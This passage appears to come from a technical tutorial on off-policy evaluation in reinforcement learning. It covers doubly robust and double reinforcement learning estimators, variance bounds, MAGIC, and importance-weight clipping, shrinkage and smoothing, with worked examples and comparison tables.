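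The estimate is unbiased for any Q̂, provided the ratios are correct. Under the behaviour policy, ρₜ × Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) in a given state averages to Σₐ π(a | sₜ) × Q̂(sₜ, a), which is V̂(sₜ). The two model terms therefore cancel on average and leave ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁). If Dₜ₊₁ averages to the true value of the next state, then Dₜ averages to the true value of the current one. Applying this step backward from the end of the trajectory shows that the estimate at the first decision is unbiased.

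Thomas and Brunskill write the same estimator without the recursion:

V̂(s₁) + Σₜ Wₜ × (rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

The bracket is the amount by which the reward and the next state turned out better than predicted.

### Why the Q-function needs separate data

The cancellation argument assumes that Q̂ is fixed while the logged actions vary. If the analyst fits Q̂ to the same trajectories, Q̂ varies with those actions and the argument fails. In the extreme case, a very flexible regression reproduces every logged outcome, so all the bracketed terms are zero and the estimator reduces to the direct method, with any bias that method has.

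Fitting Q̂ on half of the log and evaluating on the other half avoids bias but wastes data. Jiang and Li instead divide the log into k parts, evaluate each part with a Q̂ fitted to the others, and average the results. This uses every trajectory for evaluation and keeps the estimate unbiased. The target policy must not be learned from the evaluation trajectories either, but it can share training data with Q̂. An analyst who has already set data aside to find a new policy can therefore fit Q̂ to the same data.

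### Where the remaining variance comes from

Jiang and Li give the variance of the recursion exactly. Write Δ = Q̂ − Q for the error of the fitted Q-function. Leaving out the discount factor, and taking everything given the history before step t,

Var(Dₜ) = Var(V(sₜ)) + E(Var(ρₜ × Δ(sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ)) + E(ρₜ² × Var(rₜ)) + E(ρₜ² × Var(Dₜ₊₁)).

- Var(V(sₜ)) comes from chance in where the environment goes next. Some states are worth more than others, and the log records only the one that occurred.
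- E(Var(ρₜ × Δ | sₜ)) comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of action. Only this term depends on Q̂, and it is zero if Q̂ is exact.
- E(ρₜ² × Var(rₜ)) is the reward noise, multiplied by the squared ratio.
- E(ρₜ² × Var(Dₜ₊₁)) carries the variance of all later steps back to the current one. The squared ratio multiplies it at every step, so noise from late decisions still grows exponentially.

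The table shows the variance per trajectory in the ten-step example for four choices of Q̂.

| Q-function | Without reward noise | With reward noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere (per-decision importance sampling) | 279 | 357 |
| 0.5 per remaining decision, whatever the action | 58 | 136 |
| 0.8 per remaining decision, whatever the action | 5.9 | 84 |
| Exact | 0 | 78 |

A crude model removes most of the variance that any model can remove. The estimator in the row with 0.8 per decision has the same variance as weighted per-decision importance sampling in a large log, because normalising the weights has the effect of subtracting a baseline, which here is the average reward of 0.8 at each step.

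With the exact Q-function, the doubly robust estimator still has a variance of 78 over ten steps, because the reward noise at step t is multiplied by the weight Wₜ, whose second moment is 1.36ᵗ, and these second moments sum to 78. Over 50 steps, the variance is about 18 million, compared with about 110 million for per-decision importance sampling, so a perfect model reduces it only sixfold.

Random transitions also add variance. Jiang and Li propose a variant that also subtracts the predicted value of the next state, which removes the noise from transitions but requires the true transition probabilities. Using fitted probabilities instead introduces a bias, which they bound by the product of the largest total error in those probabilities, the largest value, and the (discounted) number of steps.

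### Mountain car, sailing, donations and safe improvement

Jiang and Li tested the estimator in three simulated problems. In each, the logged data came from a random policy. They trained a good policy on separate data and mixed it with the random policy in four proportions to make the target policies.

In mountain car, a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. The experiment used a horizon of 100 and an evaluation log of 5,000 trajectories, split between fitting Q̂ and computing the estimate. With a suitable split, the doubly robust estimator beat per-decision importance sampling, weighted or not, in all four settings, although the importance sampling estimators used the whole log. It usually beat them even with a constant guess in place of Q̂. Estimates outside the possible range of values were truncated, which probably helped the noisier methods most.

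In the sailing problem, a boat crosses a 10 × 10 grid in a shifting wind. Weighted importance sampling performed as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four settings. In another, the doubly robust estimator outperformed every other method, including the direct method, by a wide margin. Thomas and Brunskill point out that elsewhere in these experiments the direct method often did better than the doubly robust estimator.

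The donation problem used a simulator fitted to 3,754 sequences of 22 emails to potential donors. The variant that assumes accurate transition probabilities had the lowest error for every target policy. But the test favoured this variant, because its transition model was fitted in exactly the same way as the simulator and only the reward model had too few features.

Their last experiment tested whether better estimates lead to better decisions. In mountain car, an algorithm generated candidate policies from part of the data and scored each one on the rest by its estimate minus C standard errors. It kept the random policy if no candidate scored above that policy's value. With doubly robust estimates, the algorithm accepted policies much further from the random one and obtained considerably higher returns than with importance sampling. The least cautious setting, C = 0, did best for both estimators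 because most candidates were good, so they repeated the test with candidates designed to be as bad as possible. Small values of C then led to harmful choices, and with 5,000 trajectories the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same C.

### A floor on the variance

No choice of Q̂ gets below 78 in the noisy ten-step example, and Jiang and Li show that this is a limit of the problem, not of the estimator. They calculate the *Cramér–Rao lower bound*, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can have given what the data reveal about the unknown quantities. They assume finite sets of observations and actions, but not that the recorded state is Markov, so every history counts as its own state. Their proof covers problems with a single reward at the end. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation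 in Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to rewards at every step and to continuous states, as a limit for large samples. Per trajectory, the bound is

Var(V(s₁)) + Σₜ E(Wₜ² × Var(rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) | history up to aₜ)).

Setting Δ to zero in the variance formula and unrolling the recursion gives exactly this expression, so an exact Q-function attains the bound.

The ten-step example shows where the squared weights come from. Ten decisions allow 1,024 sequences of actions, and if nothing is Markov, the average last reward could differ after each one. A log of n trajectories contains each sequence about n / 1,024 times, so with noise of variance 1, the estimated average after one sequence has a variance of about 1,024 / n. The target policy's value includes that average multiplied by the sequence's probability under the target policy. Squaring those probabilities, multiplying by 1,024 / n and summing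 over sequences gives 21.6 / n, which is the second moment of W₁₀ divided by n. The earlier decisions contribute 1.36 / n, 1.85 / n and so on, for a total of 78 / n.

Kallus and Uehara prove that this bound grows exponentially with the horizon if the outcomes stay noisy and the policies do not become more alike over time. Under these conditions, no method can avoid exponential growth without making assumptions about the state. The bound is the same whether or not the analyst knows the behaviour policy. Estimating that policy's probabilities when they are already known can therefore improve an estimator that is above the bound, as Zhou and colleagues found in 2025, but cannot take it below the bound.

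### Using the Markov assumption

If the state is Markov, the analyst can pool all trajectories that reach the same state and action, regardless of their earlier history. In the example, about n / 2 trajectories take each action at the tenth decision, so that decision's contribution to the variance falls from 21.6 / n to (0.8² + 0.2²) × 2 / n = 1.36 / n. The bound falls from 78 to 13.6 for ten steps and from 18 million to 68 for 50 steps. Running the target policy itself gives variances of 11.6 and 58.

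The marginalised weight μₜ replaces Wₜ in the bound. Jiang and Li had already derived a version for finite problems in which each state can occur at only one time step. Kallus and Uehara prove the general version and show that the bound grows at most quadratically with the horizon when rewards and μₜ are bounded.

They also construct an estimator that attains it in large samples, which they call *double reinforcement learning* because it learns two functions:

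1. Divide the trajectories into parts, as in the k-fold method above.
2. For each part, fit Q̂ and the visitation weights μ̂ on the other parts.
3. On the part left out, compute V̂(s₁) + Σₜ μ̂ₜ × (rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)), and average over all trajectories.

The weights can come from any method for learning visitation ratios, including the fitted procedure that van der Laan and Kallus published in 2026. The estimate converges to the truth if either Q̂ or μ̂ does. It attains the bound if both converge and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. Each function can therefore converge quite slowly. With 10,000 trajectories, 1/√n is 0.01, so errors somewhat below 0.1 in each would be small enough. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) proves the same product rule for processes that run indefinitely.

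In the ten-step example, marginalised importance sampling with the exact ratio has a variance of 20, and adding the exact Q-function lowers it to 13.6. The direct method also reaches 13.6. Kallus and Uehara note that the direct method also matches the doubly robust estimator's variance in other problems where the states and actions are few enough to tabulate, so the weighted correction helps mainly when Q̂ comes from a model that might be wrong.

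They tested this in a simulated problem with a horizon of 30, two actions and one continuous state. The behaviour policy was known and very different from the target. To make a model wrong, they gave it the square of the state instead of the state. The table shows root mean squared errors with 4,500 trajectories.

| Estimator | Both models right | Q-function wrong | Visitation weights wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
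| Per-decision importance sampling | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 21.5 | 21.5 | 53.5 |
| Direct method | 0.43 | 10.8 | 0.43 |
| Doubly robust, cumulative weights | 6.6 | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Double reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 5.5 | 0.44 |

The errors of the weighted methods are noisy, and the 34.4 has a standard error of 9.6. Even so, the wrong Q-function apparently made the sequential doubly robust estimator less accurate than using no Q-function, although the estimator remains unbiased. A bad control variate adds noise, which the cumulative weights magnify.

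The recorded state was Markov in this comparison. In the earlier variation on the ten-step example, it is not Markov, because the last reward depends on the first action. The true value there is 0.8. The sequential doubly robust estimator gives 0.8 on average with any Q̂, but double reinforcement learning converges to 0.5, because the hidden dependence makes both fitted functions wrong.

### Normalising and blending

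Thomas and Brunskill divide the weights at each step by their sum over the trajectories, as in weighted per-decision importance sampling. Their *weighted doubly robust* estimator is

(1/n) × Σᵢ V̂(s₁,ᵢ) + Σₜ Σᵢ (Wₜ,ᵢ / Σⱼ Wₜ,ⱼ) × (rₜ,ᵢ + V̂(sₜ₊₁,ᵢ) − Q̂(sₜ,ᵢ, aₜ,ᵢ)).

The weighted doubly robust estimator, which normalises the importance weights, is consistent but biased in small logs. In the ten-step example, normalising reduces the variance caused by a constant error in the model. With the Q-function that predicts 0.5 per decision, the variance is 58 with plain weights and 5.9 with normalised ones.

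With a single trajectory, the weighted estimator is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value if Q̂ does not depend on the action, but not in general. They state this result without the condition. With an exact Q̂ and no reward noise, a single trajectory in the example gives 8, the target policy's value, because every bracketed term is zero. A good model therefore reduces the small-sample bias as well as the variance.

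When transitions or rewards are random, the brackets are not zero even if the model is perfect, and large weights can make the correction add more error than it removes, in which case the direct method is better. *MAGIC*, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining", computes a series of estimates, each of which uses the weighted doubly robust formula up to some step j and the model alone after that. The series runs from the direct method to the full weighted doubly robust estimator. MAGIC then takes the weighted average of these estimates that minimises the estimated variance plus the estimated squared bias.

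Suppose the direct method has a bias of −3 and almost no variance, while the weighted estimator has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. An equal mixture has a bias of −1.5 and a variance of 2.25, for a mean squared error of 4.5.

Measuring the bias requires knowing the true value. Thomas and Brunskill instead build a confidence interval around the weighted estimate and take each candidate's bias to be its distance from the interval. (Their text describes a 10% interval, but their formula uses a 50% one.) If the true value is 8, the interval runs from 6 to 10, and the direct method gives 5, the estimated bias is −1, although the true bias is −3. MAGIC therefore gives the model too much weight when data are scarce. As the log grows, the interval narrows around the true value, which makes the estimate consistent.

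They compared the methods on four small problems, with 128 repetitions each:

- In a 4 × 4 gridworld, the weighted doubly robust estimator was the best of the methods that use weights on every step, and in one setup none of the others came within a factor of ten of its mean squared error.
- In ModelFail, the fitted model converges to the wrong environment, so the direct method's error stops falling at some point. The weighted estimator's error kept falling.
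- In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes correct but the transitions are random. The direct method won, and MAGIC came close to it without quite matching it.
- In Hybrid, the state is only partly observed early in a trajectory and fully observed later, as when a tutoring system starts out knowing little about a student. MAGIC beat every other method by using weights early and the model late. A version that could only mix the two ends of the series did relatively poorly.

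### Fitting the Q-function to reduce variance

Ordinary regression makes Q̂ accurate on average, but the variance of the doubly robust estimator depends much more on errors at some state-action pairs than at others. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, therefore fit Q̂ by minimising the estimator's variance directly.

For one decision and a deterministic target policy, this is a weighted regression on the records where the logged action matches the target's. If b is the probability that the behaviour policy takes that action, a regression aimed at the target policy's own actions would weight each record by 1 / b, while this one uses (1 − b) / b². The weight is 90 instead of 10 when b is 0.1, and 0.12 instead of 1.1 when b is 0.9. An action that the behaviour policy always takes gets a weight of zero, because the choice is not random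 and adds no variance for Q̂ to reduce.

The new version often had much lower error on classification data sets like those above. On one handwritten-digit data set with a uniformly random behaviour policy, the error was 0.045 for inverse propensity scoring, 0.031 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.014 for the new version. The table shows errors on sequential problems, each with the largest evaluation log tested.

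| Problem | Trajectories | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Variance-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelFail | 512 | 0.072 | 0.395 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| ModelWin | 512 | 0.062 | 0.556 | 0.897 | 0.668 |
| 4 × 4 maze | 2,048 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Mountain car | 2,048 | 10.9 | 2.51 | 2.76 | 2.17 |
| Cart pole | 512 | 3.80 | 0.310 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

The gains over the ordinary doubly robust estimator are mostly modest, and both versions still perform poorly in ModelWin. In mountain car with 1,024 trajectories, the ordinary version was slightly better.

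Long horizons also make the Q-function harder to fit, because the regression weights contain the square of the running weight from earlier decisions. At the last step of the ten-step example, the squared weights reduce 1,000 trajectories to an effective sample size of about six. The Q-function that minimises the variance in theory is then very hard to estimate from the logged data.

### When both models are wrong

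A doubly robust estimator is designed to give a good estimate if either of its two models is right. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) examines the case where both are wrong. The paper estimates an average from a sample in which some outcomes are missing. This is off-policy evaluation with one decision, where the logged action is whether a person's outcome was recorded and the target policy records everyone's.

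In Kang and Schafer's simulation, half of the outcomes are missing. Four hidden variables determine both the outcome and the chance of recording it, but the analyst sees only distorted versions of the four and uses them to fit simple models of the outcome and of the chance of recording it. In a sample of 200, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation, and the usual checks revealed nothing wrong with either model. Each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. Kang and Schafer tried several doubly robust estimators, and none beat plain regression, which is the direct method. The methods that weight by inverse probabilities did badly when some of the estimated probabilities were small.

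This is because, for one decision, the correction multiplies the outcome model's error by 1 − b / b̂, where b is the true probability and b̂ is the analyst's estimate. If b is 0.05 and b̂ is 0.01, the factor is −4, so the correction makes the error four times as large and reverses its sign. The correction reduces the bias in a given state only if b̂ is more than half of b, and small probabilities are easy to get wrong by a factor of two.

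Even mild errors can do this over many steps. In the ten-step example, an analyst might believe that the behaviour policy takes the first action 45% of the time and use a Q-function that predicts 0.5 per decision. The true value is 8. The direct method gives 5, per-decision importance sampling converges to 12.3, and the doubly robust estimator converges to 9.9, so combining the two wrong models still helps. With 50 decisions, the true value is 40, but the direct method gives 25 and the doubly robust estimator converges to 172. Normalising the weights lowers the doubly robust estimator's limit to 41.5, though this works so well only because the example has a single state.

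In *Comment*, one of several published responses, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) welcome the simple setting because it is enough to bring out the main issues. They describe the disagreement as one between two schools of statistics, one that models outcomes and one that weights observations.

Off-policy evaluation often has an advantage over the missing-data problems Kang and Schafer had in mind, because the software that made the logged decisions also recorded their probabilities. One of the two models is then exactly right, and a poor Q-function cannot bias the sequential doubly robust estimator. The estimator can still be very noisy, as the error of 34.4 in the simulation by Kallus and Uehara shows. When the data are hospital records, the analyst has to estimate the doctors' probabilities, so Kang and Schafer's objection applies in full.

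## Weight clipping

The doubly robust estimator still multiplies each correction by an importance weight, so a few very large weights can dominate it. *Clipping*, also called truncation, caps the weights at a threshold M. Clipped importance sampling estimates the value as

V̂_M = (1/n) × Σᵢ min(Wᵢ, M) × Gᵢ.

### Bias and variance with a fixed cap

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, gives the bias exactly. For trajectories it is

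E(V̂_M) − V(π) = −E_b((W − M)⁺ × G),

where (W − M)⁺ is the part of the weight above the cap, or zero if the weight is below it. If no return is negative, the estimate can only be too low on average. The shortfall is the expected return that the removed weight would have carried.

The variance has a simple upper bound. Since min(W, M)² is never more than M × W,

Var(V̂_M) ≤ M × E_b(W × G²) / n = M × E_π(G²) / n.

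If the returns have finite variance, a cap therefore keeps the estimator's variance finite even when the unclipped weights have infinite variance, as with the two Gaussian policies earlier.

In the ten-step example, a cap of 10 affects only the trajectories that take the first action nine or ten times, whose weights are 27.5 and 110. These trajectories contribute 3.49 of the target policy's value of 8. Clipping their weights to 10 reduces that contribution to 10 × (10 × 9 + 1 × 10) / 1,024 ≈ 0.98. This lowers the estimate's expected value to 5.49, a bias of −2.51, and reduces the variance per trajectory from 1,865 to 210.

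For n trajectories, the mean squared error is 6.32 + 210 / n with the cap and 1,865 / n without it. Clipping gives a lower error only when there are fewer than about 262 trajectories, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias.

Capping the running weight on each reward introduces less bias. The weights on the first four rewards in the example never exceed 1.6⁴ ≈ 6.55, so a cap of 10 does not change them, and the total bias is −0.88 instead of −2.51.

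Clipping biases estimates of safety costs downward, so a dangerous policy would look safer than it is. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses clipped running weights to estimate these costs for a candidate policy, and avoids the bias by assuming that no weight exceeds the cap.

Clipping does not solve the problem of long horizons. With 50 decisions and a cap of 10, it bounds the variance at about 16,000 per trajectory, compared with 10.5 billion without clipping, but the estimate converges to about 2.2 instead of the true value of 40.

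### Raising the cap as the log grows

A fixed cap leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove, so the cap M has to grow with the sample size n. Ionides proves that the clipped estimate converges to the true value if M grows without limit but more slowly than n, because the bias and the variance bound, M × E_π(G²) / n, then both go to zero. He recommends M = √n as a general rule. The constant of 1 in front of √n is a natural default because the weights average 1.

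The table gives the mean squared error in the ten-step example, with the cap in brackets where it varies.

| Trajectories | No cap | Cap of 10 | Cap of √n | Best possible cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.3 | 10.5 | 11.2 (7.1) | 10.3 (12.9) |
| 100 | 18.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 (10) | 7.0 (18.8) |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 6.5 | 1.38 (31.6) | 1.28 (54.7) |
| 10,000 | 0.187 | 6.3 | 0.176 (100) | 0.176 (99.8) |

Beyond about 12,100 trajectories, √n exceeds the largest possible weight and the rule stops clipping altogether.

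The argument for the square root concerns unbounded weights. Suppose the density of the weights falls off like z^−(α+2) for large z. The bias from clipping at M then shrinks like M^−α. If α is below 1, the weights have infinite variance, and the best cap grows like n^(1/(1+α)), which is faster than √n and faster still when the tail is heavier (smaller α). If α is above 1, the variance is finite, unclipped importance sampling already converges at the usual rate, and clipping improves only the lower-order terms of the error.

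A cap that rises too slowly can be worse than no cap. With M = n^0.25 and α = 1.5, the squared bias falls only as n^−0.75, more slowly than the unclipped variance, which falls as 1/n. In a Gaussian example, Ionides also found that bias eventually overwhelmed the estimate with a cap of n^0.25, while a cap of n^0.75 removed too little variance.

The square-root rule can also fail badly at a realistic sample size. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a made-up problem in which the chance of a reward falls steadily across 100 actions, from 0.1 for the first to 0.001 for the last. The logging policy takes action 50 with probability 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly. A policy that always takes action 1 therefore has a ratio of 1,980 whenever that action appears in the log. With 50,000 records and a cap of 100, its estimated value averages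 about 0.005, against a true value of 0.1. The estimate for action 50 stays correct at 0.051, so action 50 looks like the best choice, because clipping penalises policies that differ from the logging policy whether or not they are worse. Raising the cap to √50,000 ≈ 224 only raises the estimate for action 1 to 0.011.

### Clipping after a baseline or normalisation

In the ten-step example with 1,000 trajectories, plain clipping has a mean squared error of 1.28 even with the best possible cap. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, has a mean squared error of about 0.055.

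Plain clipping does badly because it removes weight from the whole return. If the analyst subtracts a baseline β from the returns and adds it back at the end, the bias is −E_b((W − M)⁺ × (G − β)). With β = 5, the average logged return, and a cap of M = 10, the bias shrinks from −2.51 to −1.17 and the variance from 210 to 35.

Another option is to clip the weights and then divide by the sum of the clipped weights. With a cap of 10, the estimate converges to 7.50, and its large-sample variance is 6.6 per trajectory, compared with 55 for weighted importance sampling without a cap. By these large-sample figures, the capped estimate has the lower mean squared error up to about 190 trajectories.

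### Switching to a model

Instead of capping a large weight, the analyst can stop using it and rely on a fitted reward model for that action. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, call this estimator SWITCH. For single decisions with a threshold τ, each record contributes

ρ × r × 1(ρ ≤ τ) + Σₐ π(a | s) × r̂(s, a) × 1(ρ(s, a) > τ),

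where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first part is inverse propensity scoring on the actions with small ratios, and the second is the direct method on the rest. A threshold of zero gives the direct method, and a very high one gives inverse propensity scoring. Using the doubly robust estimator in the first part gives *SWITCH-DR*.

For a single decision from the ten-step example, the earlier model predicts a reward of 0.9 for the first action. With τ = 1, the estimator uses this prediction for the first action, whose ratio is 1.6, and importance-weighted logged rewards for the second. The estimate averages 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the bias is −0.08. With reward noise, the variance is 0.08, compared with 2.00 for inverse propensity scoring and 1.37 for the doubly robust estimator with the same model.

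If the model predicts zero everywhere, SWITCH drops the records with large weights, which is called *trimming*. Trimming the trajectory weights at 10 in the ten-step example gives a bias of −3.49 and a variance of 131, which is more bias but less variance than capping gives.

Wang and colleagues also show that if states rarely repeat and the rewards may follow any pattern, no estimator can improve on inverse propensity scoring by more than a constant factor in the worst case. SWITCH's gains come from a reward model that is at least somewhat accurate. If there is only one state, rewards can be learned from repeated observations, and *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that a switching estimator with the right choice of actions is within a constant factor of the best possible. With enough data, that estimator becomes plain importance sampling, which again amounts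 to a cap that rises with the sample size.

### Shrinkage and smoothing

Other methods replace the hard cap with a smooth function of the weight. The table shows the results of applying five of them to the weights of the ten-step trajectories that take the first action six, eight, nine or ten times.

| Method | New weight | Setting | 0.43 | 6.87 | 27.5 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | min(W, M) | M = 10 | 0.43 | 6.87 | 10 | 10 |
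| Optimistic shrinkage | λW / (W² + λ) | λ = 100 | 0.43 | 4.67 | 3.21 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic | W / (1 − λ + λW) | λ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 4.33 | 7.53 | 9.24 |
| Exponential smoothing | W^β | β = 0.5 | 0.66 | 2.62 | 5.24 | 10.5 |
| Logarithmic smoothing (reward of 1) | log(1 + λW) / λ | λ = 0.1 | 0.42 | 5.23 | 13.2 | 24.8 |

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive the first two by minimising bounds on the error of a doubly robust estimator. If nothing is known about the quality of the reward model, the bias is at most the average weight removed, for rewards and predictions between 0 and 1. Trading that off against the average squared new weight means minimising, for each action,

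2λ × |ŵ − w| + ŵ²,

where w is the original weight and ŵ the new one. The solution is min(w, λ), so clipping is the cautious choice. If the bound instead takes account of how well the model fits, the quantity to minimise becomes λ × (ŵ − w)² + w² × ŵ², and the solution is λw / (w² + λ). This weight rises to a peak of √λ / 2 and then falls back towards zero, which amounts to trusting the model completely where the log has least to say.

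Su and colleagues compared clipping with optimistic shrinkage in 108 conditions built from nine classification data sets, choosing λ with hindsight. With a trained reward model, clipping was significantly better in 49 to 58 conditions, depending on how they trained the model, and shrinkage was significantly better in 28 to 30. With no reward model, clipping was better in 21 conditions and shrinkage in 51. Shrinkage also changed which reward model worked best. Once the weights were shrunk, the variance-minimising fit of Farajtabar and colleagues was as good as the best model in only 18 conditions, while an ordinary regression weighted by w² was as good as the best in 62.

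In 2021, Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proposed a family of weights that average W with 1:

((1 − λ) × Wˢ + λ)^(1/s).

Setting s = −1 gives the harmonic weight in the table, which cannot exceed 1/λ. Defensive importance sampling uses the same formula, but here all the data come from the behaviour policy, so the estimate is biased. If the target and behaviour policies are identical, though, the formula leaves every weight at 1.

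Aouali and colleagues smooth the weights with a power, using either (π / b)^β or π / b^α, with β and α between 0 and 1. A value of 1 restores the original weight. Their motive is partly practical, since a hard cap is flat above M and a learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps gets no signal from records above the cap. Capping the denominator instead, as in π / max(b, τ), treats all actions rarer than τ as equally rare, while a power preserves their order.

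Logarithmic smoothing, from Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, acts on the weighted reward, replacing ρ × r with

log(1 + λ × ρ × r) / λ.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimator's variance is at most 1 / (λn), even though the new weight has no upper limit. Unlike the harmonic weight, the new weight leaves some bias when the policies are identical. For example, with λ = 0.1, a reward of 1 then counts as 0.953.

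Researchers disagree about whether to cap the weight or the weighted reward. Ionides prefers to cap only the weight, because capping the weighted reward cuts off the large outcomes that contribute most to the estimate. Sakhi and colleagues find that capping the weighted reward minimises their upper bound on a policy's expected loss. The two methods give the same result when every reward is either 0 or 1.

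Metelli and colleagues tested two Gaussian policies close to the point where the variance becomes infinite. With 1,000 samples, the average absolute error was 5.8 for plain importance sampling, 5.1 with normalised weights, 4.2 with clipping and 2.1 with the harmonic weight. On classification data, the harmonic weight did about as well as normalising. Optimistic shrinkage sometimes failed. On a letter-recognition task with 20,000 records and no reward model, its error was 0.34, compared with 0.011 for plain importance sampling. Su and colleagues had found optimistic shrinkage the better choice without a model, but they chose λ with hindsight.

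### Choosing the threshold from the data

A natural way to choose the cap is to estimate the mean squared error for each candidate and pick the cap with the lowest estimate. The variance is easy to estimate because clipped weights are bounded. The bias is harder to estimate because it depends on the part of the weights above the cap, which clipping was meant to avoid.

Ionides estimates the bias from clipping at M by averaging the removed part, (W − M)⁺ × G, over the log. To estimate the mean squared error, he squares this average, subtracts an estimate of the noise that squaring adds, and adds the estimated variance. The error estimate is unbiased if the weights have finite variance, and in his examples the cap chosen with it did about as well as √n and not much worse than the best cap. But most 50-trajectory logs from the ten-step example contain no weight above 10, so the estimated bias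 for a cap of 10 is zero, although the true bias is −2.51.

Wang and colleagues bound the bias without using the logged rewards. For each logged state, they add up the target policy's probabilities for all actions with ratios above τ, including actions that never appear in the log, and multiply the sum by the largest possible reward. They then choose the τ that minimises the estimated variance plus the square of this bound. On ten classification data sets, SWITCH-DR with this rule beat the other methods, and its threshold was not far from the best possible. The MAGIC estimator's rule tended to fall back on the direct method because it underestimated the model's bias.

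However, the rule is very cautious. In the single-decision example above, it assumes that the model could be wrong by as much as 0.8, when the actual bias is 0.08. If we ignore noise in the variance estimate, the rule would switch to the model only with fewer than three records, although switching is better with up to 300. This may be why *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that tuned SWITCH-DR almost never switches. In 94.9% of 2,700 configurations, the selected threshold was higher than the largest weight, which made the estimator identical to the ordinary doubly robust one.

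For long trajectories, the probability under the target policy that the weight exceeds the threshold is a sum over sequences of states and actions. Computing it requires a model of the environment, so the shortcut for single decisions is unavailable without one.

Su and colleagues estimate three bounds on the bias and use the smallest. Adding two standard errors to each bound, as their theory suggests, worked best with deterministic rewards but much less well with noisy ones. In a ranking task, a threshold chosen with hindsight did far better than the one their procedure chose. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) caps the weighted outcomes at an adaptively selected level, with guarantees for finite samples.

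The best threshold also depends on the target policy, since a policy close to the logging policy needs little or no clipping. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) derives a separate threshold for each policy by minimising a bound on the error of the clipped doubly robust estimator.

### What the error bounds gain

Bounds on the mean squared error say little about rare disasters, and unclipped importance sampling is prone to them. If the weights have finite variance, the standard guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most of order

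√(E_b(W²) / (δ × n)).

The bound is proportional to 1/√δ, so cutting the risk of a larger error from 5% to 0.1% makes it seven times as wide. Metelli and colleagues prove that the errors really are that large for some pairs of distributions, so a better proof could not remove this dependence in general. Harmonic weights with λ of order 1/√n replace the 1/δ inside the square root with log(1/δ), and the same cut in risk then widens the bound by only about half. Clipping also gives log(1/δ) if the cap is of order √(n × E_b(W²) / log(1/δ)).

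These bounds depend on the second moment of the weights, not on the largest weight, which helps a lot when the largest weight is huge but very rare. In 5,000 runs of a test with 30 records, plain inverse propensity scoring had an error above 5 about 2% of the time, and the harmonic version never did.

Error bounds for clipped weights still depend on the second moment. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) proves that for some pairs of distributions every estimator has an error of at least order √(E_b(W²) × log(1/δ) / n) with probability δ. In the running example the second moment grows by 36% per decision, so the bounds from clipping whole trajectories still widen exponentially with the horizon.

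Sakhi and colleagues measured how tight such bounds are for single decisions. For one classification data set, the table gives the relative gap between the upper bound on a policy's expected loss and the true expected loss.

| Records | Clipping, older bound | Clipping, new bound | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.917 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.441 | 0.197 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

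Most of the improvement comes from a better analysis of clipping, and the smoother estimator adds a smaller gain. The same approach extends to guarantees for learned policies.

### Does clipping hide poor overlap?

A serious objection to clipping is that it makes a bad log look adequate. In the ten-step example, clipping at 10 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 trajectories from about 46 to about 151, although the log is no better than before. The estimate now has a bias of −2.51, which its small standard error does not reflect.

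Checking an estimate by trying several caps can mislead. If the log contains no trajectory with nine or ten first actions, every cap above 6.87 gives the same answer, and the estimate looks robust because the important data are missing. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a simulation study of advertising systems, avoids this by calculating overlap from the policies, separately from the clipped weights. Its caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave average errors within 0.52 percentage points of each other at every level of overlap.

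*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that clipping weights at 50 had no effect when the logging policy gave every action a probability of at least 0.02, because no weight could exceed 50. When the minimum probability was 0.005, clipping lowered the median error of inverse propensity scoring from 0.111 to 0.090, but that of the doubly robust estimator barely changed, from 0.038 to 0.037.

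The analyst can answer the objection by reporting how much weight the clipping removed. Unclipped weights average 1, so the expected amount removed is 1 minus the average clipped weight. In the ten-step example this is 0.27. Returns lie between 0 and 10, so the estimate can be at most 2.7 too low on average, which is close to the actual shortfall of 2.51.

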